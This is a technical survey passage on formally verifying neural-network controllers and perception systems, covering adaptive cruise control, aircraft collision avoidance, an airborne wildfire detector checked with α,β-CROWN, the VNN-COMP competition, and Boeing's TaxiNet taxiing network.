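Teuber and colleagues trained one network with 128 ReLUs and another with 256. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how closely the straight lines followed the curves.

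The larger network was unsafe. It chose a forbidden action on about 3 percent of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. The researchers then trained it further, starting about 13 percent of the practice runs inside the regions where the verifier had found violations. After two rounds of this, they proved it safe everywhere except when the gap was at most 0.08 and the two cars were moving at nearly the same speed. They propose an emergency-braking controller for that region, so the complete guarantee would cover the network together with its backup.

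The experiment used A = B = 100 and T = 0.1. If the units are metres and seconds, the car can brake at about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, which no road car can match. The rule holds for any positive values, but the proof about the network would have to be repeated with realistic ones.

Other tools did much worse on this problem. With a 12-hour time limit, six general-purpose solvers ran out of time or memory or returned "unknown". Of four closed-loop tools, only NNV proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the retrained system was safe for 0.1 seconds, starting from 0.009 percent of the states.

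The researchers also tried to prove with NNV that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV could not represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to trim the region. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" part of the original network's range even though that network had known counterexamples. The trimming had removed the states closest to the edge, where unsafe actions are most likely.

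### Results for vertical collision avoidance

A safety envelope can come from earlier work on a different controller. Jeannin and colleagues used differential dynamic logic to prove one for the ACAS X family. Teuber and colleagues used that envelope to check neural networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that advise a pilot to climb or descend. They report that the earlier work also showed the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

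A near-collision here means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The analysis covers intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet and encounters 6 to 40 seconds ahead. There are eight cases, one for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 0.35 | None |
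| Do not descend | Proved safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

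In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The number of regions is a poor measure of risk because a region can be tiny and pilots may rarely encounter it. The regions are more useful as a complete list of places where the network needs retraining or a backup.

The two proofs also cover less than the word "safe" suggests. The analysis ignores the advisory "clear of conflict", so it does not cover a network that fails to warn the pilot when it should. If the advice after "do not climb" is to climb or descend, the next decision falls under one of the six unsafe cases. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they also found counterexamples in the two "safe" cases.

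### Brakes, sensors and the driver in front

The table below shows how much the cruise-control rule depends on its assumptions. The first row repeats the earlier example, and each of the other rows changes one assumption about the car.

| Assumption | Gap needed for full acceleration at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| Original example | 17.35 m |
| The sensors may overstate the gap by 0.5 m and understate the closing speed by 0.5 m/s | 19.23 m |
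| The car keeps accelerating for 0.2 s after the command to brake | 20.49 m |
| A wet road reduces braking from 5 to 3 m/s² | 25.42 m |

A car that applied the original rule on the wet road could accelerate at a gap of 18 metres and then be unable to stop in time. Engineers can allow for all these effects if they know the worst case, but the car must then keep a larger gap. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) addresses the sensors by extending ModelPlex to systems whose exact state the monitor cannot observe.

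The assumption that the car in front never brakes matters far more. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the closing speed is zero, and under that assumption the rule is correct to permit full acceleration at a gap of 0.35 metres.

In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, had already proved a rule without this assumption. Let f be the speed of the following car, l the speed of the car in front, B the braking that the following car can rely on, and D the hardest braking of the car in front. The gap must then exceed

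f²/(2B) − l²/(2D) + (1 + A/B)(AT²/2 + fT).

With both cars at 25 m/s, D = 8 m/s² and the other values as before, this comes to 41.3 metres. Loos and colleagues extended the proof to any number of cars on a straight highway, including cars that change lanes. The result depends on every car obeying the rule and leaving enough room behind the one in front. They also assumed that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly.

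Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied VerSAILLE to this harder situation, in which the other car may accelerate or brake at any time and the reaction time and braking power of the network's car may vary within limits. They proved one envelope for following another car and one for driving ahead of it. The fallback is to brake when following and to accelerate when ahead, so a car with close traffic in front and behind could need to do both at once, and the two separate proofs do not resolve that conflict.

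The researchers trained a network in a widely available highway simulator and tried to verify it. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had listed 14,917 regions with forbidden actions. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop. Cars in the simulator rarely brake that hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

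Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network with many more emergency stops. It did not crash in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. Similarly, Teuber and colleagues' network for a simulated airship flew 30,000 time steps without a crash because the dangerous sequences of wind gusts almost never occurred at random, but verification found unsafe actions in large parts of the input space.

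The simulator also had faults. In its default configuration, the "brake" command lowered the car's target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have crashed even with emergency braking, which contradicted the proof. The simulator's coarse time steps caused the contradiction, which disappeared in a run with finer steps. A disagreement between a proof and a simulation can therefore come from a fault in either one, and someone has to investigate which matches a real car.

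### Proof in advance or a check on every action

Prebet and colleagues also tested their first network with a monitor. Without one, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the car in front braked hard. With a monitor that replaced forbidden actions with braking, it never crashed. A shield, which picks the permitted action the network ranks highest, also prevented every crash. So a network that would fail any advance proof can still be usable, as long as each run starts inside the invariant.

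Monitoring takes much less work to set up. Evaluating the formula takes a little arithmetic per decision, however large the network is, whereas the time for an advance proof can grow exponentially with the network's size. Once the cars are in use, though, each one needs a working monitor and a working fallback. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addressed part of this problem by generating controller programs and monitors with proofs that extend to the executable code.

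Both approaches can reject harmless actions because the envelope assumes the worst case. In the original example, the rule forbids full acceleration at a gap of 17 metres. If the controller acted again after 0.4 seconds instead of 0.5, the car would still have 12.84 metres left and need only 11.66 to stop. A monitor would have braked unnecessarily, perhaps with another car close behind. An advance proof is just as strict, but its false alarms take up engineers' time without disturbing anyone on the road.

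The approaches differ most in how they handle a violation. If an advance proof fails, engineers can retrain the network before deployment, but if a monitor rejects an action, the vehicle needs a safe alternative immediately. A car can usually brake, but Prebet and colleagues note that some systems have no obvious fallback, and for those an advance proof is more attractive.

However, a verified network on an icy road would keep choosing actions that are safe only on a dry one. The network does not need the controller monitor, but it still needs something like the model monitor to detect when its guarantee no longer holds.

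### Towards real vehicles

None of these studies put a verified network in control of a car on a road. Bohrer and colleagues tested their verified controller and monitors on ordinary robotics hardware. The closest recent work on cars is Ishii's *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026). Autoware is open-source driving software that companies and researchers use on real vehicles, though Ishii tested it only in simulation. He examined the part that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. This part uses conventional control methods and no neural network.

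Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified model of this controller stays close to the path and can reach the next target point at an acceptable speed. He then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and checked the recordings against the model's conditions. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results in the simpler of two simulators were as follows:

| Outcome | Share of recorded segments |
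|---|---|
| Passed the monitor and reached the target | 83.9% |
| Failed the monitor but reached the target (false alarm) | 1.1% |
| Failed the monitor and missed the target | 5.7% |
| Passed the monitor but missed the target | 0.0% |
| Did not meet the proof's starting conditions | 9.4% |

In the more detailed simulator, the share of segments that passed the monitor and reached the target fell to 77.3 percent, and again none passed and then missed the target. The absence of such misses is an experimental finding, because the proof shows only that some permitted sequence of actions reaches the target, and Autoware might have chosen a different one. A tolerance of 0.05 metres raised false alarms from 1.1 to 6.6 percent in the simpler simulator.

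The proof gave no guarantee for about a sixth of the segments in the simpler simulator, because they either did not meet its starting conditions or failed the monitor. The proof also covers only how well the car follows its path, so it does not rule out a path that leads into an obstacle. Ishii checked the recordings after the drives but did not use the monitor to intervene during a drive, which he leaves to future work.

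More complicated motion is a further obstacle. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a drone whose equations of motion are too complex for KeYmaera X and the other tools that can prove safety over unlimited time. The paper therefore splits the problem into two parts, one that leaves out the drone's overall motion and one that covers only a limited time.

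## An airborne wildfire detector

The collision-avoidance and cruise-control networks take at most five numbers as input. Many other AI components take camera images, each with hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and engineers can rarely state a requirement pixel by pixel. The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between the defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, addresses this problem for an infrared system that detects wildfires from the air. The researchers describe a physical change, such as a fire growing stronger, with one or a few numbers, and the verifier searches over those numbers instead of the pixels.

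The project has produced two papers with the same short title, *veriFIRE*. Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) proposed the first requirement, and Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) added a second and ran both through a verifier. The extent of the system's use is unclear. In their introduction, Refaeli and colleagues write that Elbit is considering it for use on aircraft, but they later describe the networks as "already integrated and deployed" in the operational system. Both could be true if Elbit has installed the networks in a product it is still trying out.

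Infrared sensors on the aircraft record a stream of images. A first network picks out suspicious spots, and the system cuts out a square of 25 by 25 pixels around each one, along with the matching square from an earlier image without a fire. A second network takes these 1,250 pixel values and outputs a score for how likely it is that a fire has started. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers verified only the second network, a convolutional network with 92,481 parameters. Its first layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

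For training and testing, a simulator adds artificial fires to infrared recordings from real flights. From far away, a new fire is smaller than one pixel, so the simulator can simply add its signal to the background.

### What the customers wanted

Most verification of image networks concerns robustness to small pixel changes. Amir and colleagues found that potential customers had little interest in this and instead wanted to know that if the system detects a small fire in a scene, it will also detect a stronger fire there. The more obvious requirement, that the network recognise every possible fire, was too hard to state rigorously.

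Let b be the background, t the pattern of the fire and f the network's score. Amir and colleagues required that, for any two intensities s₁ ≥ s₂,

f(b + s₁·t) ≥ f(b + s₂·t).

They called this local consistency when it holds for one background and one fire pattern, and global consistency when it holds for all of them. Refaeli and colleagues checked a weaker version of local consistency, which compares each stronger fire only with the original one:

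f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s between 1 and 2.

If this holds and the system detects the original fire, it also detects any fire in the same place that is up to twice as strong. But the score can fall as the fire grows, provided it stays above its starting value. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.5 and the score is 0.4 at s = 1, 0.7 at s = 1.3 and 0.45 at s = 1.6. These values are consistent with the weaker requirement, but the system detects the fire at s = 1.3 and misses the stronger one at s = 1.6, which the customers wanted to rule out.

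The weaker version is easier to check because researchers can compute the original fire's score in advance, so the query involves only one run of the network. The stronger version compares two unknown intensities, so the query needs two copies of the network. VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, could not express this directly. Users had to merge the copies into one larger network, which prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the language that allows several copies. The 2026 competition included 50 problems in the new format about whether collision-avoidance networks are monotonic, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Researchers can therefore now write down the stronger fire requirement, though it may fail more often.

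### Turning intensity into a single input

A verifier normally accepts a lower and an upper limit for each input. If every pixel had its own range, the verifier would also have to consider images in which some of the fire's pixels brighten while others dim, which a strengthening fire does not produce. Refaeli and colleagues avoided this by adding a layer in front of the detector:

L(s) = b + s·t.

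L is an ordinary linear layer with the fire pattern as its weights and the background as its constant term. The combined network f(L(s)) takes only the fire's intensity, s, as input, and the verifier searches for an s between 1 and 2 at which f(L(s)) is less than f(L(1)).

For example, suppose an image has two pixels with background values of 0.20 and 0.30, and a fire adds 0.10 to the first and 0.02 to the second. Then L(1) = (0.30, 0.32) and L(2) = (0.40, 0.34). As s increases, the image moves along the straight line between these two points, and the verifier considers only images on that line.

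### Turning blur into four inputs

The second requirement concerns the sensor. Its optics spread the light of a point-like fire over neighbouring pixels, and small differences in manufacturing make some sensors blurrier than others. The manufacturer supplied a function ψ(x, y, σ) that gives the spread over a 5-by-5-pixel patch, where x and y are the fire's position within the central pixel and σ describes the blur of the individual sensor. According to Refaeli and colleagues, laboratory measurements confirmed that the function's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

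If E places the patch in the middle of the current image and I is the fire's intensity, the requirement is

f(b + E(I·ψ(x, y, σ))) ≥ τ

for every position within the central pixel, every σ in the manufacturing range and every intensity between I₀ and I₁. The developers chose the alert threshold τ to keep false alarms on fire-free recordings down to an acceptable rate. They then used random simulations to find I₀, the weakest fire that the network classified satisfactorily. The limits on σ and I are confidential.

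The function ψ is a nonlinear simulation that verifiers cannot easily handle, so Refaeli and colleagues trained another network, B, to imitate it. B has 18,521 parameters, takes x, y, σ and I as inputs and outputs the 25 pixel values of the patch. The query then becomes

f(b + E(B(x, y, σ, I))) ≥ τ.

The same approach works for any physical change that a network can imitate well, but the resulting guarantee is about the imitation.

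### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

Refaeli and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. Its basic method is bound propagation with straight lines instead of fixed numbers as limits. The toy network from the opening section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x between 0 and 1, shows the difference. Plain intervals could not prove that y ≤ 0.6.

The first ReLU is always active, so it equals x. The second is undecided, because its input, x − 0.5, can be negative or positive. For an undecided ReLU with input z, the verifier uses αz as a lower limit, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. This limit is always valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The upper limit is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

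Since the network subtracts the second ReLU, the lower limit on that ReLU gives an upper limit on y:

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5).

| α | Upper limit on y | Its largest value for x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x + 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With α = 1, the verifier replaces ReLU(x − 0.5) with x − 0.5. The x terms then cancel, giving y ≤ 0.5 without the case split used in the opening section.

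In a larger network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each undecided ReLU with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed how to choose the α values together using gradients, much as in training a network. The verifier computes how the final limit changes with each α and adjusts the values to tighten the limit. The verifier can stop at any time, because a poor choice of α makes the limit looser but never false.

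### Branch and bound

Adjusting the slopes is not always enough. Take y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.75), again with x between 0 and 1, and the requirement y ≤ 0.3. The true maximum is 0.25, so the requirement holds. Both ReLUs are undecided, and the upper limit on the first is 0.5x, which gives

y ≤ 0.5x − α(x − 0.75).

The best choice, α = 0.5, gives a limit of 0.375, which is too high. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0.5, above which the first ReLU's output is positive. Below 0.5, both ReLUs output 0, so y = 0. Above 0.5, the first ReLU outputs x − 0.5, and setting α = 1 for the second gives y ≤ 0.25. Both limits are below 0.3, which completes the proof.

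Branch and bound repeats this process. The verifier computes limits for each part of the problem, discards the parts where the limits prove the requirement and splits the rest again. It stops when no parts remain, when it finds a counterexample or when time runs out. It can split on a ReLU, as here, or on the range of an input. *Fast and Complete* describes splitting on inputs as ineffective for images, which have too many inputs, but this method suits problems with only a few. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

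Each split adds a condition that early versions of fast bound propagation could not fully use. Suppose that in the half where x ≥ 0.5, the verifier has found the limit y ≤ 1 − x. This limit is at most 0.5 in that half, but calculating it over the whole range of x, from 0 to 1, gives 1. Here the verifier could shorten the range of x. But when it splits on a ReLU deep inside a network, the boundary between the two cases can depend on many inputs at once.

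Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Beta-CROWN* by adding a multiple of the condition to the limit. Since x − 0.5 is never negative in this half, y ≤ 1 − x + β(x − 0.5) is valid there for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x. The verifier uses gradients to adjust the β values too. On a standard set of image problems, the new method was up to a thousand times faster than earlier verifiers, which solved a separate linear program for each part.

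### Results

Refaeli and colleagues ran one query of each kind per background:

| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the combined network | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexample found | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Timed out | None | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |
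| Hardware for each query | One CPU | One graphics processor |

The paper's description of the set-up gives 1,698 blur queries, using a subset of the 2,011 backgrounds used for intensity, but its results section gives 2,011. The second figure is more likely to be right because the three outcomes add up to it.

The reported average of 2,188 seconds per blur query is also misleading, because it counts each timeout as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as the full four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds and brings the whole experiment to about 6,200 hours of GPU time. The intensity queries took about 126 hours of CPU time in total.

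A counterexample for intensity does not necessarily mean the system would miss a fire. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the requirement fails but the alert still sounds. Refaeli and colleagues do not report how large the drops were or how many crossed the alert threshold. Some drops may be tiny, since the two sides of the requirement are equal at s = 1, where even a rounding error could decide the result. Still, the network often violates a rule that seems obvious for a fire detector, even when only the fire's strength changes.

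The blur counterexamples are more serious, because in each the score falls below the alert threshold. The developers had chosen the minimum intensity because the network detected fires satisfactorily at that level in random simulations. In at least 212 backgrounds, the network misses the fire at some permitted combination of position, blur and intensity, unless the error comes from the imitation network.

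The 1,251 timeouts are hard to interpret. Counterexamples took 44 seconds to find on average, and the limit was four hours, which suggests that many of the unresolved backgrounds have no violation, or have violations only in very small regions. This evidence is weak, because a violation that is hard to find would also cause a timeout. The system's owner therefore has no guarantee for these backgrounds.

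### What the proofs leave out

Each proof covers one recorded background, and the intensity proofs also fix the fire pattern. If the 2,011 backgrounds were a random sample of what the aircraft will encounter, the intensity requirement would hold for about 56 percent of future backgrounds, plus or minus two percentage points. This would be a statistical estimate, and its margin is probably too narrow because images from the same flight tend to resemble each other. Global consistency would require a formal description of every landscape the aircraft could fly over, which nobody has.

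Neither requirement limits false alarms, because a network that gave every image the highest possible score would satisfy both. The evidence that false alarms are limited is still statistical and comes from the flight recordings used to set the threshold. The proofs also don't cover the first network. If it misses a fire, the second network never receives the image.

The blur proofs also depend on the imitation network B, which nobody has verified. Refaeli and colleagues report that B's errors in training and validation were below the sensor's noise floor, and conclude that the errors are negligible. This assumes that changes smaller than the noise do not affect the detector's verdict, which neither query checks. In their introduction, they warn that small random changes to the input can make accurate networks fail.

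The developers can easily check the counterexamples for this problem by running each one through the manufacturer's original function. The proofs are harder to repair. One option is to let each of the 25 pixel values differ from B's output by up to the noise level, but this would raise the number of inputs from 4 to 29 and make an already difficult query harder. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify B in future work.

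### Using the failures

The developers examine the counterexamples to find which background textures or fire patterns cause the failures, then use the findings to create more training data and retrain the network. When a query times out, they may narrow the ranges or change the verifier's settings. Refaeli and colleagues consider the process already useful, but they say verification needs more work before it can become part of Elbit's standard development process, partly because industrial networks are often larger than this one.

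They do not report results for a retrained network, so it is not yet known how many of the failures retraining removes. The proofs for a retrained version should include backgrounds not used in the retraining, because retraining may fix the known failures without improving the network's behaviour elsewhere.

### How the yearly competition works

The yearly verification competition gives some idea of whether better verifiers could settle the remaining queries. Researchers propose sets of problems, each with its own networks, requirements and time limits. The time limits in a set are meant to total at most six hours, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 problem sets. The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools and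 30 sets, 24 of them in the main track.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing for no answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if it is right more than about 94 percent of the time. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each set gets 100. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN 2,344 out of 2,400 in the main track, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814.

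Some results should be treated with caution. ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems in a set that uses small transformer-based image networks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets. A false proof would be hard to detect in this set because the proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

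The competition also tests for false proofs directly by including problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only recorded wrong answer came from this set. The veriFIRE results rely on α,β-CROWN alone, but Refaeli and colleagues wrote their queries in the standard format, so running them on a second verifier should be fairly easy.

### Small networks and wide ranges

Several of the competition's problem sets also turn physical changes into queries. The table compares α,β-CROWN's results on three of them, and on the large image classifier mentioned earlier, with the veriFIRE results:

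| Problem set | Parameters | What varies | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 342,000 to 855,000 | How far the digit is slanted | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | Distance to a vehicle and four numbers for the surroundings | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Indoor camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Position or angle of the camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
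| Large image classifier | 138 million | Between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| veriFIRE, intensity | 92,481 | Strength of the fire | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| veriFIRE, blur | 111,002 with B | Position, blur and strength | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

Like the blur query, the first two sets place an image-generating network in front of the network under test. The indoor-camera set uses a simpler method. Its proposers computed the lowest and highest values each pixel takes as the camera moves, then let every pixel vary independently between those limits. This includes many images that no camera movement could produce, so the method suits only very small movements. The proposers' examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

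The veriFIRE networks are the smallest in the table, but the blur queries have by far the largest share of unsettled problems, despite a four-hour time limit that is much longer than most in the competition. One reason is that a convolutional network reuses its filters across the image, so it can have many ReLUs relative to its number of parameters. If the detector uses ReLUs throughout, as is common, it has about 39,600 of them, and about 6,000 of those can change their output when the central patch changes. Those 6,000 are 20 times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks has in total.

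The width of the ranges probably matters more. Proposers of competition problems can choose changes small enough for current tools to handle. For the wildfire detector, physics and manufacturing variation determine the ranges, because a fire can be anywhere within a pixel and the guarantee is meant to cover every sensor the manufacturer ships. If the limits become tight enough only when each of the four inputs is split into 100 pieces, the verifier has to check 100 million boxes for every background. α,β-CROWN's success in settling 94 percent of the main-track problems in 2026 is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on requirements from industry.

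The intensity queries also covered a wide range, but they varied only one input. If the detector uses only ReLUs and similar functions, a graph of its score (before any final rescaling) against that input is made of straight segments, which a verifier can in principle follow from one end to the other. The intensity queries are therefore among the easiest to verify for a network of this size.

Training the detector to be easier to verify is another way to make the blur queries tractable, and Refaeli and colleagues plan to develop the network's design and its verification together. The competition includes image classifiers trained in this way, and their results show that such training can reduce accuracy. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its full range, one of these classifiers labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust for 66 percent.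 For a version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

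## A camera-guided aircraft on the taxiway

Each wildfire proof covered one recorded background, but a camera guiding an aircraft produces new images continually, and each one affects where the aircraft goes next. TaxiNet, a research neural network from Boeing, helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. For each image, it estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the line (the offset) and the angle between its nose and the line (the heading). A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft left, right or straight ahead.

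Researchers have analysed TaxiNet, a research prototype, mainly with stored images and simulators. Boeing has also tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna that taxied back and forth on a runway at a NASA site in California while the pilots on board mostly kept their hands off the controls (Boeing, 2025). Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes the system as experimental and based on machine learning. Neither account names TaxiNet, so these tests don't show that the network analysed below has ever steered a real aircraft.

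### No formula for a runway

The closed-loop requirements are easy to write: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction. Nobody can write an open-loop requirement for TaxiNet, because it would have to cover a set such as "every image of a taxiway taken from two metres left of the line". Each input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and no known formula picks out the images that show a taxiway, just as none picks out images of pedestrians.

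Without such a formula, engineers can search for failures but can't rule them out. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes a study that used the VerifAI toolkit to find failures in Boeing's experimental system and retrain the network.

### Replacing the camera with its error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the camera and the network from the model altogether and put measured error rates in their place:

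1. Divide the offset into five bands, from far left to far right, and the heading into left, straight and right.
2. Run TaxiNet on 11,108 test images whose true positions are known, and count its answers. In 7,035 of them the aircraft was pointing straight. TaxiNet reported "straight" for 4,748 of these, "left" for 2,139 and "right" for 148.
3. Convert the counts into probabilities, here 67.5, 30.4 and 2.1 percent.
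4. Combine these probabilities with the controller and a simple model of how the aircraft moves. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one.
5. Pass the chain to a probabilistic model checker, which computes the chance that the system reaches a bad state.

The size of the chain depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the method works for TaxiNet, which has 24 layers, and would work for a much larger network. The model checker, PRISM, took less than a tenth of a second to analyse 29 moves of the aircraft.

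The shortest route off the taxiway takes three wrong actions in a row. The table shows the most likely route of this length, using the probabilities in the published model. The last column shows the results with a guard, described below, that rejects doubtful images.

| True state of the aircraft | Wrong action | Chance without guard | Chance with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | Turn right | 26.6% | 23.7% |
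| Right, pointing right | Go straight | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Far right, pointing right | Go straight | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| All three in a row | Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.39% |

The mirror-image route to the left adds less than 0.01 percentage points, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading 95.7 percent of the time and a right heading only 51.6 percent of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may cause the difference. Findings like this are probably more useful than the totals, because the model is very coarse. One move in it can carry the aircraft a whole band sideways, so the 0.91 percent figure is not the risk on a real taxiway.

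### A guard against doubtful images

To build the guard, the researchers ran TaxiNet on another 5,554 images and looked for patterns in its internal values that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When a new image produces one of these patterns, the guard rejects the image and the system reads the camera again. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 18 percent. On the remaining images, TaxiNet chose the correct offset band 65.8 percent of the time, up from 62.4 percent, and the correct heading band 76.0 percent of the time, up from 70.0 percent. These gains are modest, but they compound because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several errors. In the table, the chance of leaving the taxiway falls by more than half.

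The error rates are estimates from a finite number of images. TaxiNet recognised 1,017 of the 1,972 right headings, which is compatible with a true rate of about 49 to 54 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn this uncertainty into a confidence interval for the chance of an excursion. FACT was much slower than PRISM and could not analyse more than three moves within two hours.

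To get even that far, they had to treat errors that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the right in the 398 images where it was far to the left, but with so few images, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.75 percent. In the one small case where they could compare results with and without this assumption, the intervals barely differed.

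### Errors that last

The calculation assumes that each image is drawn independently from the same distribution as the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave relaxing it to future research. The result can depend heavily on it, as a simple example shows.

Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway if the network misreads three images in a row, and the network misreads 2 percent of images. If the errors are independent, the chance that any given three images are all misread is

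0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or 8 in a million.

Now suppose that all the errors come from low sun. Glare is present 2.5 percent of the time and lasts for many images, and while it lasts the network misreads 80 percent of them. The overall error rate is still 0.025 × 0.8 = 2 percent, so a table of error rates would look the same as before. But the chance of three misreadings in a row is now

0.025 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128,

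which is 1,600 times higher. Collecting more test images would not correct the mistake. It would only narrow the confidence interval around the 2 percent, which was right all along.

The guard has the same weakness. If each image has an independent 17.9 percent chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row happen about 3 times in 100 million. However, the aircraft barely moves between pictures, so whatever spoils one image will probably spoil the next. The system might abort often on a badly lit stretch.

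Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found an effect of this kind in TaxiNet's own data. When they remeasured the error rates separately for bright and dark images, TaxiNet's heading estimate was correct for 91.25 percent of the bright images and 53.87 percent of the dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of lighting and computed the chance of straying too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. In this calculation, the aircraft starts centred and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90 percent.

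| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case chance of an excursion |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled, as if the light changed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in good light and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis in the dark. It may be roughly right as an average over many trips. Judging by the accuracy figures, about 57 percent of the images were dark. If the same share of trips were entirely dark and the rest entirely bright, the average would be about 33 percent.

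TaxiNet's errors are so common in this model that an excursion is likely with or without long runs of bad light, so pooling did not cause a 1,600-fold error here. Assuming independence distorts the estimate most when errors are rare, as they would need to be in a system fit for passengers.

Watson and colleagues proved a rule for unpredictable sequences of lighting conditions. It resembles the loop invariant for cruise control. Suppose that any aircraft that meets a certain condition at the start of a stretch fails during it with probability at most ε, whatever the light, and meets the same condition at the end if it doesn't fail. Then its chance of failing within k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.03 and ten stretches, the limit is 26 percent.

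Separating bright from dark leaves the same problem within each kind of lighting, because the model still treats errors there as independent. Worn paint could mislead the network for a hundred metres even in perfect light. Engineers could add a scenario for worn paint too, but someone has to think of each such condition and collect labelled images of it.

### What the camera has to get right

A proof that allows for any report from the network doesn't need error rates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to derive the weakest assumption, the least demanding requirement on the network's reports that still keeps the aircraft within its limits.

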